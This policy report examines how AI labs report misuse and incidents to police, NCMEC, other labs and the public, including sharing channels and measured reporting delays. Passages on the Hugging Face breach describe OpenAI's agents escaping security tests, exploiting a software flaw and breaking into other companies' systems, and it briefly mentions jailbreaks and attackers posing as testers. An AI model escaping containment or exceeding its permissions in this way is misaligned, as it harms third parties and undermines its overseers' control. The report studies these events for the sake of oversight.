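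British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September the province announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). If the province wins its lawsuit, labs will have a strong financial reason to report more users, whatever Parliament decides.

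### Should labs report more users?

People who want a lower threshold can point out that it is hard for a lab to judge imminence from a chat. The lab can tell that a user keeps returning to the subject of shootings, but not whether there are guns in the house. The police can often find out, so it makes sense for the lab to pass on serious worries and let the police judge how urgent they are.

However, a new law might not lower the threshold much. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal standard probably wouldn't "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI said it had. She wanted the law to require a report when a company is deeply concerned about a threat, but also to be narrow enough to protect users' privacy.

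*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. Geist says a lower threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and innocent people could face police investigations "or worse". He adds that the same standard would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle those too. He would require companies to publish their criteria for disclosing information to the police and how many disclosures they make each year. Bill C-34's reporting rules are close to his proposal.

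The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects on different grounds, arguing that a police report is a last resort and that a law focused on it may neglect earlier decisions about how chatbots are designed. OpenAI has said that referring users to the police too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, thinks even Bill C-34 goes too far. In an Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions, he argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to send false alarms to the police, who would then read private conversations without the judicial authorisation they would otherwise need. The fines are a weak basis for this prediction, because the bill fines companies for breaking its rules, and none of those rules requires them to call the police. Fear of a lawsuit like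 British Columbia's seems more likely to make companies send false alarms.

### How many innocent users would a lab refer?

The false-alarm problem is mostly arithmetic. O'Leary says ChatGPT has "hundreds of millions of users". The example below uses a number of that rough size, but its other figures are invented. A lab has 500 million users, and in one year 100 of them plan to kill someone and reveal it in their conversations. The lab's automated system flags 90% of those 100 and 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then review each flagged account. With a strict threshold, they refer 80% of the dangerous users they see and 1% of the innocent ones. With a loose threshold, they refer 90% and 5%.

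| Group | Dangerous users | Innocent users | Innocent users for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 500 million | About 5 million |
| Flagged accounts | 90 | About 500,000 | About 5,600 |
| Referred under the strict threshold | 72 | About 5,000 | About 69 |
| Referred under the loose threshold | 81 | About 25,000 | About 309 |

Nearly everyone the lab refers to the police is innocent, even though its system flags only one innocent user in a thousand and its reviewers clear most of those. The loose threshold catches nine more dangerous people but refers another 20,000 innocent people, or about 2,200 for each extra dangerous person caught. Staff would also have to review almost 1,400 accounts a day, so few accounts could each get the attention of a dozen employees.

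The result depends heavily on how many dangerous users there are, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, the strict threshold would lead to about seven referrals of innocent users for each referral of a dangerous one, a ratio many people would accept. If OpenAI published the results of the review Solomon described, outsiders could at least replace some of the invented figures with real ones.

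The acceptable ratio also depends on what the police do with a referral. Checking 2,200 names against police records might be justified if it finds one more potential killer, but sending armed officers on 2,200 visits would not be. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a records check alone would have turned up the earlier visits and the firearms. Records checks would harm innocent users less than visits would, although the police would still receive private conversations from thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

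### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American companies have much less discretion over CSAM, which they must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC receives the reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, including 1.5 million with some connection to generative AI. The AI-related count was 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to a separate NCMEC page.

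Amazon AI Services sent more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, about 73%. Amazon told the US Senate that it created this reporting account for material found by automatically scanning data for AI projects. NCMEC says the reports contained no actionable information about offenders or victims. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that Amazon had given "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. Without those details, the police had nobody to look for and NCMEC could not ask a website to remove anything.

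Amazon replied in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that these safeguards could not provide as much detail as its consumer-facing tools. Its staff later reviewed the material. According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, 99.60% of the 1,098,047 reports were false positives. Amazon retracted those reports and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. It also gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material, so at least some of the missing information was available.

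This high false-positive rate was partly deliberate. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, the company intentionally used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning". Such a threshold is sensible for keeping abusive images out of training data, because wrongly discarding a harmless picture makes almost no difference, but it is a bad way to decide what to send to an organisation that helps the police find abused children.

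Amazon's reports also didn't describe misuse of an AI model. The images came from the public web, and Amazon removed them before training. NCMEC counted them as AI-related because its form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford CIS, notes that companies tick the same box for old images in training data, newly generated images and written requests for such images. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to break down its figures by type (Ossoff, 2026).

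Without Amazon's submissions, there were about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, roughly six times the 2024 total rather than 22 times. More than 182,000 of them involved offenders who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. The problem is therefore serious and probably growing, though some of the increase may come from companies searching for this material more actively.

The legal duty encourages reports like Amazon's. No law specifies what information a company must include, according to an NCMEC statement that Senator Chuck Grassley quotes in a letter to the centre. A company that sends a nearly empty report has met its obligation, and NCMEC has to work out what to do with it. Techdirt argues that companies also over-report because the penalties and bad publicity for missing something are so severe. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports lacked enough information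 to show where the offence had occurred. NCMEC had to sort through more than 21 million reports to find the 53,000 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

A law that fined labs for failing to report a dangerous user, but not for reporting a harmless one, would create the same incentive to over-report. Amazon could retract more than a million mistaken reports about image files with little harm to anyone, but a mistaken report about a user can lead to a police visit, which the lab can't undo. The AI safety laws may have the opposite problem, because their thresholds are so high that labs might report almost nothing.

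Pressure from those who receive the reports may improve them. NCMEC warns companies whose reports consistently lack substance. It also publishes a list of companies that, in more than half of their 2025 reports, did not show where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, Elon Musk's xAI and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. Senator Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies, including Amazon AI Services and xAI, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon AI Services and xAI improved significantly in early 2026, and that more of them now lead to referrals the police can use or to requests to remove the material.

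## Sharing findings in confidence before publication

A lab that catches a hacker can pass what it knows to other labs, security vendors and governments long before it publishes anything. In the hospital's case, the lab could give other labs the hacker's server addresses so they can look for the same person among their own customers. It could also give a vendor the malware's fingerprints and tell CISA which hospital is under attack.

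AI labs already share some findings through private contacts. A warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to the account behind the Kenyan political posts, and Anthropic says it shared the GTG-1002 indicators privately. Companies and agencies have also set up or proposed several formal channels.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams label documents under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely recipients may share the information.

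- **TLP:RED** is only for the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** can go to people in the recipient's own organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** can also go to the organisation's clients if they need to know.
- **TLP:GREEN** can circulate within the recipient's wider community, but not on public websites.
- **TLP:CLEAR** can go to anyone.

The lab's choice of label can determine whether the hospital gets a warning. If the lab sends the server addresses to a vendor as TLP:AMBER, the vendor may warn the hospital if it is a client. If the lab adds STRICT, the vendor has to keep the addresses within its own organization. Under TLP:GREEN, the addresses could reach security teams at many hospitals.

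The labels are not legally binding by themselves, so a sender has to trust recipients to follow them or bind recipients by contract. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to sharing AI-related cyber information voluntarily, says the agency follows the labels when it passes information to companies, other agencies and foreign partners.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Sharing information about an attacker carries legal risks. If a lab gives its competitors a server address that turns out to belong to an innocent security tester, and they all close the tester's accounts, the tester might sue. Competitors that exchange information and then turn away the same customer could also be accused of collusion under antitrust law.

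The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. It lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). The Act applies to cyber threat indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server, and to defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks that server.

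K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the Act's main protections for companies that meet its conditions. They are shielded from liability and antitrust claims, and the public can't obtain what they share through freedom of information requests. They also keep their legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. CISA's playbook adds that the Act prohibits regulators from using shared information in enforcement.

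These protections have a large gap for AI misuse. According to the playbook, information about AI qualifies only if it is also a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. The server addresses in the hospital's case should qualify, but an account of how a user tried to design a missile or a description of a propaganda campaign probably would not. A lab that shares such information has to rely on contracts and its lawyers' judgement.

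In early December 2026, the Act is in force only under a stopgap that expires on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the Act then lapsed until 12 November, and again for several days in early 2026.

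On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the information sharing law for ten years. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill includes this renewal but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only with new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

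Another lapse would not stop companies from sharing. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that uncertainty slowed sharing in 2025 but did not end it. The security chief of Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations exchange threat information, reported that companies were less willing to tell the government about threats and that the government seemed to share less in return. Software companies consulted their lawyers more often before sharing, and that delay could matter a great deal to a hospital if the attacker needs only a few hours.

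### Who can use the formal channels

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Legal protection | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Confidentiality and antitrust safeguards | The Forum says members have shared information, but gives no figures |
| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Companies, US agencies and foreign governments | AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | The 2015 Act, if the information qualifies | Lost about 100 contractors in July 2025 |
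| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit, and approved organisations receive | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems | Anonymised data | Launched in October 2024 |
| AI-ISAC, a planned sharing centre | Not settled | AI security threats | Not settled | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse | Agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source developers | Software vulnerabilities | Unclear at launch | Operating since July 2026 |
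| SAFE, a proposed exchange | Labs, AI users, vendors and researchers, with governments as observers | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents | No formal safe harbour | Still a draft in September 2026 |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that the Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

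*Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Members might share jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. *Threats* are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. This category includes information about suspected attackers and technical indicators. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks.

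These categories concern the models more than the people criminals attack with them. If the hospital's attacker posed as a security tester to get past the safeguards, the lab could share the trick as a vulnerability and the attacker's details as a threat. If the attacker only asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, the case would be harder to fit into these categories. Ordinary fraud and propaganda fit even less well, so OpenAI's warning to Anthropic may well have gone through another channel.

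A year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. But the update doesn't say how often or how quickly members shared information, or whether anyone banned an account as a result. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses labs' safety practices, had already written that "details on implementation and use are unclear", and the update does little to clarify them.

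The most specific example concerns distillation, or copying a model by training another model on its answers. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing methods through the Forum to detect and combat distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation directly threatens the labs' own business, so this doesn't show that they would work as hard to protect others, such as a hospital.

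The Forum told NIST in a presentation that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Sharing a case with other members therefore does not fulfil any legal duty a lab has to tell a government. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings for governments as a separate, often informal activity, and calls for clearer legal protections to encourage responsible sharing.

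Attackers can also move to a lab outside the group. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. The Forum has no Chinese members, even though DeepSeek's models dominated the Artex installations the FBI described. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models.

### CISA's joint programme

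In January 2025, CISA published its playbook for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its programme for working with companies and other governments. Organisations outside the programme can send information by email.

The playbook's checklist of information to share includes much of what critics said was missing from Anthropic's GTG-1002 report. It lists server addresses, file fingerprints, the attacker's techniques, the sender's confidence in any attribution, and harmful prompts with the model's responses. A hospital or a vendor would rarely have those prompts and responses. Partners can send CISA publications before release, so a lab could share a draft threat report while there is still time to warn victims. CISA says it may anonymise the information, add to it, pass it on and notify victims.

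The playbook does not cover risks to human life and health, which partners have to handle through their own procedures. The lab could therefore send CISA the technical details of the attack on the hospital through this channel, but it would have to deal with the danger to patients separately.

It is unclear how well the programme can still do this work, which matters because a lab that finds an attack in progress needs a contact who will answer that day. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a contract with the technology firm ICF expired in July 2025 and that, according to one source, the number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10. In May 2026, an industry source told Axios that cuts across CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Both accounts rely on anonymous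 sources, and the programme may have recovered since.

The government has also weakened the protection for group discussions. It replaced a council in which companies and agencies discussed threats to critical infrastructure, and the new council, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the old one's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Companies valued those protections for letting them discuss incidents without risking antitrust or regulatory action.

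### A separate centre for AI threats

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which members exchange warnings. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI. It gave the job to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

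In February 2026, a senior CISA official said the AI-ISAC was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. Its announcement (White House, 2026) is about finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, although CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse for threat information. If the hospital's attacker used an unknown software flaw, the lab could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, but the announcement doesn't mention reports about the attacker's account or prompts.

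Gold Eagle sends some of its reports through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a submission through a university counts as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 Act. When the firm gave this warning, two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how it would keep submissions confidential.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres should handle AI threats. This makes sense for server addresses and malware, which hospitals can use the same way whether or not an AI was involved. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop that AI-assisted phishing may turn out to be "still phishing", though he left open the possibility that AI threats are fundamentally different. The case for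 a new centre is stronger for prompts and account behaviour, which labs can act on but hospitals mostly can't.

### Learning from incidents through MITRE and SAFE

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 as part of a project with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE then considers whether to admit the reporter's organisation to a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other cases (MITRE, 2024).

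This gives companies a reason to contribute, and anonymity makes doing so less embarrassing. But anonymised cases are better for learning how attacks work than for catching a particular attacker. The announcement did not list OpenAI or Anthropic among the project's collaborators or state how many incidents members had already shared.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would ask much more of its members. The proposal comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, and its drafters include Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August.

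Members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, and some near misses. They would preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and its permissions. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and describe their repairs within 90 days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary report within 30 days.

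The alliance wrote the draft after AI agents escaped from security tests, but the trigger could also cover deliberate misuse, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The rule is sensible because a hijacked agent and one acting on its own can look identical at first. A member could report the break-in at the hospital without deciding which kind of agent was responsible. The criminal running the agent wouldn't file a report, so the duty would matter only if the lab, the hospital or another company with evidence had joined the alliance.

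SAFE's founders compare it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose their failures. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused some of the incidents behind the proposal, are not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. In September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

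### What secrecy gains and costs

SAFE's proposed timetable allows four business days for a confidential report and 30 days for a public one. A lab can share a suspicious server address in confidence before it has finished investigating, and the attacker is less likely to notice and switch servers than if the lab published the address. A confidential report can also include details that would embarrass a victim or help other criminals if published. The Forum warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but a lab doesn't need a thorough analysis to ask whether anyone else has seen the same address.

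The organisations that most need help may be the least likely to get it. A large bank can join a sharing centre, hire a vendor and get to know people at CISA, while a small hospital may do none of these. Vendors can reduce the problem by building confidential indicators into their products, which protects customers who never see the indicators, but a hospital still has to buy the product.

Secrecy also makes it very hard to tell whether a channel works. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. Other cases may have circulated in confidence and never become public. If a lab says it warned its partners, and those partners have agreed to say nothing, outsiders have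 only the lab's statement to rely on.

Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. The Forum could publish how many indicators its members exchanged, how long the exchanges took and how many accounts members banned as a result, without identifying an attacker or a victim.

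## Measuring how late the reports are

Outsiders can't see when things happen in confidential channels, so they have to work out how late a report is from the dates that labs, CERTs, vendors and victims publish. The table below lists the seven dates that matter, and its middle column gives invented ones for the hospital's case.

| Date | In the hospital's case | Who usually publishes it |
|---|---|---|
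| Start of the activity | 1 March, when the criminal starts using the model | Hardly anyone, though labs sometimes name a month or season |
| Detection | 20 March, when the lab notices | CERTs and labs, for some cases |
| Disruption | 22 March, when the lab bans the account | Labs, usually as a month or a range |
| Notice to victims | 25 March | Hardly anyone |
| Notification of authorities | 27 March | Hardly anyone |
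| Publication | 1 June | Everyone |
| Entry in a reference catalogue | 1 December | The catalogue |

The lab publishes its report 92 days after the criminal started, 73 days after the lab noticed and 71 days after the ban. All three figures are correct, and a lab that wants to look quick will quote the 71 days. The hospital cares more about the five days between the lab's discovery and the warning to the hospital, a figure the lab probably won't publish.

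Even an exact date can be ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025" in the French network of fake news sites, which posted near-identical articles that day. If Anthropic noticed the articles the same day, it took 364 days to publish, but the delay was much shorter if its investigators found them months later.

### Intervals in real cases

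LAMEHUG, the malware that gets its commands from a language model, has one of the longest public records. According to The Hacker News, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails on 10 July 2025. CERT-UA published its advisory, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on 17 July. Its parent agency, SSSCIP, released an English summary, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), on 28 July. On 5 November, Google described the malware under another name, PROMPTSTEAL, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*. MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue entry, *LAMEHUG* (2026), gives its creation date as 21 April 2026, though it may have been published later.

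Anthropic gives only mid-September 2025 as the date it detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so the table uses 15 September. Its next threat report, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case is dated more narrowly, to June 2026, when Anthropic banned an account being used to build a surveillance platform, apparently for a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace.

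The Hugging Face breach has by far the best dates, although it was a control incident. Hugging Face, the victim, first disclosed it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) published its own account five days later. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) along with a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute.

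| Case | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | CERT-UA receives reports, 10 July 2025 | CERT-UA's advisory, 17 July 2025 | 7 |
| LAMEHUG | The same | Google's report, 5 November 2025 | 118 |
| LAMEHUG | The same | MITRE ATT&CK entry, 21 April 2026 | 285 |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic detects it, mid-September 2025 | Notices to victims and authorities | Up to about 10 |
| GTG-1002 | The same | Publication, 13 November 2025 | About 59 |
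| Anthropic's report, oldest cases | Disruption, December 2025 | Publication, 10 September 2026 | 253–283 |
| Anthropic's report, S2T | Ban, June 2026 | The same | 72–101 |
| Anthropic's report, newest cases | Disruption, August 2026 | The same | 10–40 |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face detects it, 13–15 July 2026 | Its first notice, 16 July 2026 | 1–3 |
| Hugging Face breach | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July 2026 | 1 |
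| Hugging Face breach | The same | OpenAI's first account, 21 July 2026 | 2 |
| Hugging Face breach | The same | OpenAI's full report, 26 August 2026 | 38 |
| Scam by fake lawyers | FBI alert, August 2025 | OpenAI's report, February 2026 | 154–211 |
| PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Gemini | Google finds it, date not given | Google's report, 5 November 2025 | Unknown |

The rows for LAMEHUG and the fake lawyers measure how long readers waited for a second organisation's account. The 118 days for Google's report on LAMEHUG don't mean that Google was slow, because Axios doesn't say when Google first saw the malware. The same goes for OpenAI and the fake lawyers.

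The cases in the table show that a CERT can publish a useful advisory within a week of the first reports, and that a lab can warn a victim the day after an alert. There are too few of them to show that CERTs are generally faster than labs, or to give a typical delay. OpenAI published within two days partly because Hugging Face had already made the breach public, whereas nobody had announced GTG-1002 before Anthropic did.

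The sample also leaves out cases that nobody has published yet. If a lab found an attack in January 2026 and describes it in 2027, that delay will not enter the figures until 2027. Average delays calculated today are therefore likely to be too short. Companies may also be more willing to give exact dates when they acted quickly.

### Why reports are late

Investigation often explains only part of the delay. Anthropic spent ten days responding to GTG-1002, then took another seven weeks to publish, and it doesn't explain the gap in its announcement. OpenAI's 38-day delay is easier to explain because it had the security firm CrowdStrike check its findings and asked two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

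AI can shorten this work. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A hospital without the staff or hardware to run its own model could lose days if an AI lab's safeguards blocked its investigators' requests as suspected hacking.

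Sometimes a company has the evidence but doesn't recognise what it means. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents moving through its network. On-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour.

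Labs may also delay reports to protect their sources. A lab that explains how it caught one attacker helps the next attacker avoid detection, and Anthropic has said that it holds evidence on GTG-1002 that it can't reveal. The police may also ask a company to wait while they watch a suspect. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Hugging Face's first notice mentions such a request, and Hugging Face published within days even though it had reported the breach to law enforcement. A company that did wait for the police could say so afterwards, so that readers could tell these delays from avoidable ones.

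An unrepaired software flaw is a good reason to withhold details from a report, but rarely a reason not to publish one. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It did not name the product, Artifactory, until a week later.

The most avoidable delays come from saving up cases for a periodic report. Anthropic's September 2026 report appeared 301 days after its account of GTG-1002, so a case from December was held back and published with others that Anthropic didn't disrupt until August. Collecting cases saves work and can reveal patterns, such as several unrelated groups using the same public attack framework. Anthropic may also have told its partners much sooner in confidence. But everyone else had to wait, and the later cases didn't make the December case more useful to them.

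For political cases, whether a report comes out before the vote matters more than how many days late it is. Anthropic found that a former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova had used Claude and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. It reported this 347 days after the vote. An earlier report might not have helped Moldovans, because Anthropic seems to have disrupted the operation only in December or later. Anthropic's account of the fake grassroots posts in Kenya came out well before the 2027 election they were meant to influence.

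### The argument over short deadlines

The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. It doesn't give reasons or say how short is too short, but the concern is easy to defend. In the first days of an incident, the people who understand it best are busy containing it, and they may be wrong about it. A lab that reports too early could accuse an innocent customer or alarm a hospital that nobody attacked. The Forum adds that a duty to report doesn't replace the ability to respond.

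Supporters of early warning answer that a company can have one deadline for a brief notice of what it does and doesn't know, and a later one for a full account. Hugging Face voluntarily reported in two stages. On 16 July it reported access to some internal data and credentials, and said it was still assessing the effect on customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls that "the correct level of certainty for the first notice". A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July.

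Hugging Face's first notice made an important mistake. It described an attacker who might have jailbroken a commercial model, when in fact OpenAI's agents had acted on their own. If a law had required a confident explanation of the cause within three days, Hugging Face would have had to guess. The mistake did little harm because Hugging Face admitted that it didn't know which model was responsible.

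Waiting longer to publish doesn't guarantee accuracy. Anthropic took about two months to publish on GTG-1002 and corrected its announcement the next day. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second. Outside readers can catch some errors faster than more weeks of internal review would.

A better objection is that the full account may never arrive, or that the brief one may leave out whatever embarrasses the company. In its account of 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It didn't mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which appeared in the full report five weeks later. Three days after the first account, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no timeline. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*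 (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's latest update. OpenAI eventually published a thorough report, but it was under unusual pressure from journalists and state attorneys general. A lab with a less famous case could easily stop after the brief notice, so the second report needs a deadline too.

### How the cases would have run with two reports

Suppose a rule required a brief notice to the authorities and any known victims within three days of detection, and a public account within 60 days. These deadlines are assumed only for this test.

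The reporting of LAMEHUG would have changed little. CERT-UA would have circulated a notice by 13 July, perhaps containing only the names of the malicious files and a warning not to open them. Ukrainian officials would have had up to four more days' warning, which is useful if the emails are still arriving. The notice could have left out the language model and the suspected Russian group, because officials didn't need that information to avoid the files. The full advisory already came out well within 60 days.

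For GTG-1002, the brief notice would have been due around 18 September. Anthropic warned victims within about ten days, so the rule would have got warnings to them at most a week sooner. On the third day, Anthropic might not have known which of about 30 targets the group had broken into, and some organisations would have received a warning about an attack that failed. That is a minor inconvenience for a bank or a government agency. The public account would have been due around 14 November, and Anthropic published its account on the 13th.

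The rule would have made the most difference to Anthropic's September 2026 report. The public accounts of the December cases would have been due by 1 March at the latest, at least 193 days before they appeared. The S2T case would have come out at least 12 days earlier. Some of the August cases would have met the deadline anyway. But Anthropic would have had to publish many short reports instead of one long one, and the rule would need a threshold to exclude hundreds of routine bans.

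In the Hugging Face breach, both companies would have met both deadlines if OpenAI's period began with the alert of 19 July. Hugging Face's notice could still have been more useful. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, after finding stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face then said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name on 16 July, a confidential notice listing indicators might have let OpenAI recognise its server up to four days earlier, before agents broke into more of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July.

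A brief notice would have been due before the agents broke into Hugging Face if OpenAI's period began at either of two earlier points. If it began with the alert of 27 June, the notice would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. If it began on 5 July, when staff found that someone had taken over the Artifactory server, the notice would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. OpenAI did tell Artifactory's developer about the flaw on 6 July, then resumed its hacking tests the next day.

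A government office that received a few lines about a compromised internal server probably wouldn't have stopped those tests in time. But a duty to report would have required someone at OpenAI to write the notice, and probably a manager to approve it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another, and having to report might have made them ask about it. Whether the deadline was three days or ten would have mattered less here than whether the alert of 27 June counted as an incident.

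## Choosing what to record and in what format

A notice sent within three days helps only if it contains what the recipient needs. A hospital needs server addresses that its security software can search for, while another AI lab needs to know how a criminal used the model. Most existing forms and data formats leave out one or the other.

### What existing forms ask for

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems that labs, security agencies, incident databases and the OECD use to collect reports of problems with AI, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA and MITRE. The shortest form, for reporting security flaws to OpenAI, had 7 fields, while MITRE's form for incidents involving AI systems had 53. CISA's form had between 28 and 45, but CISA has since revised it. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and 8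 coordinated with other organisations.

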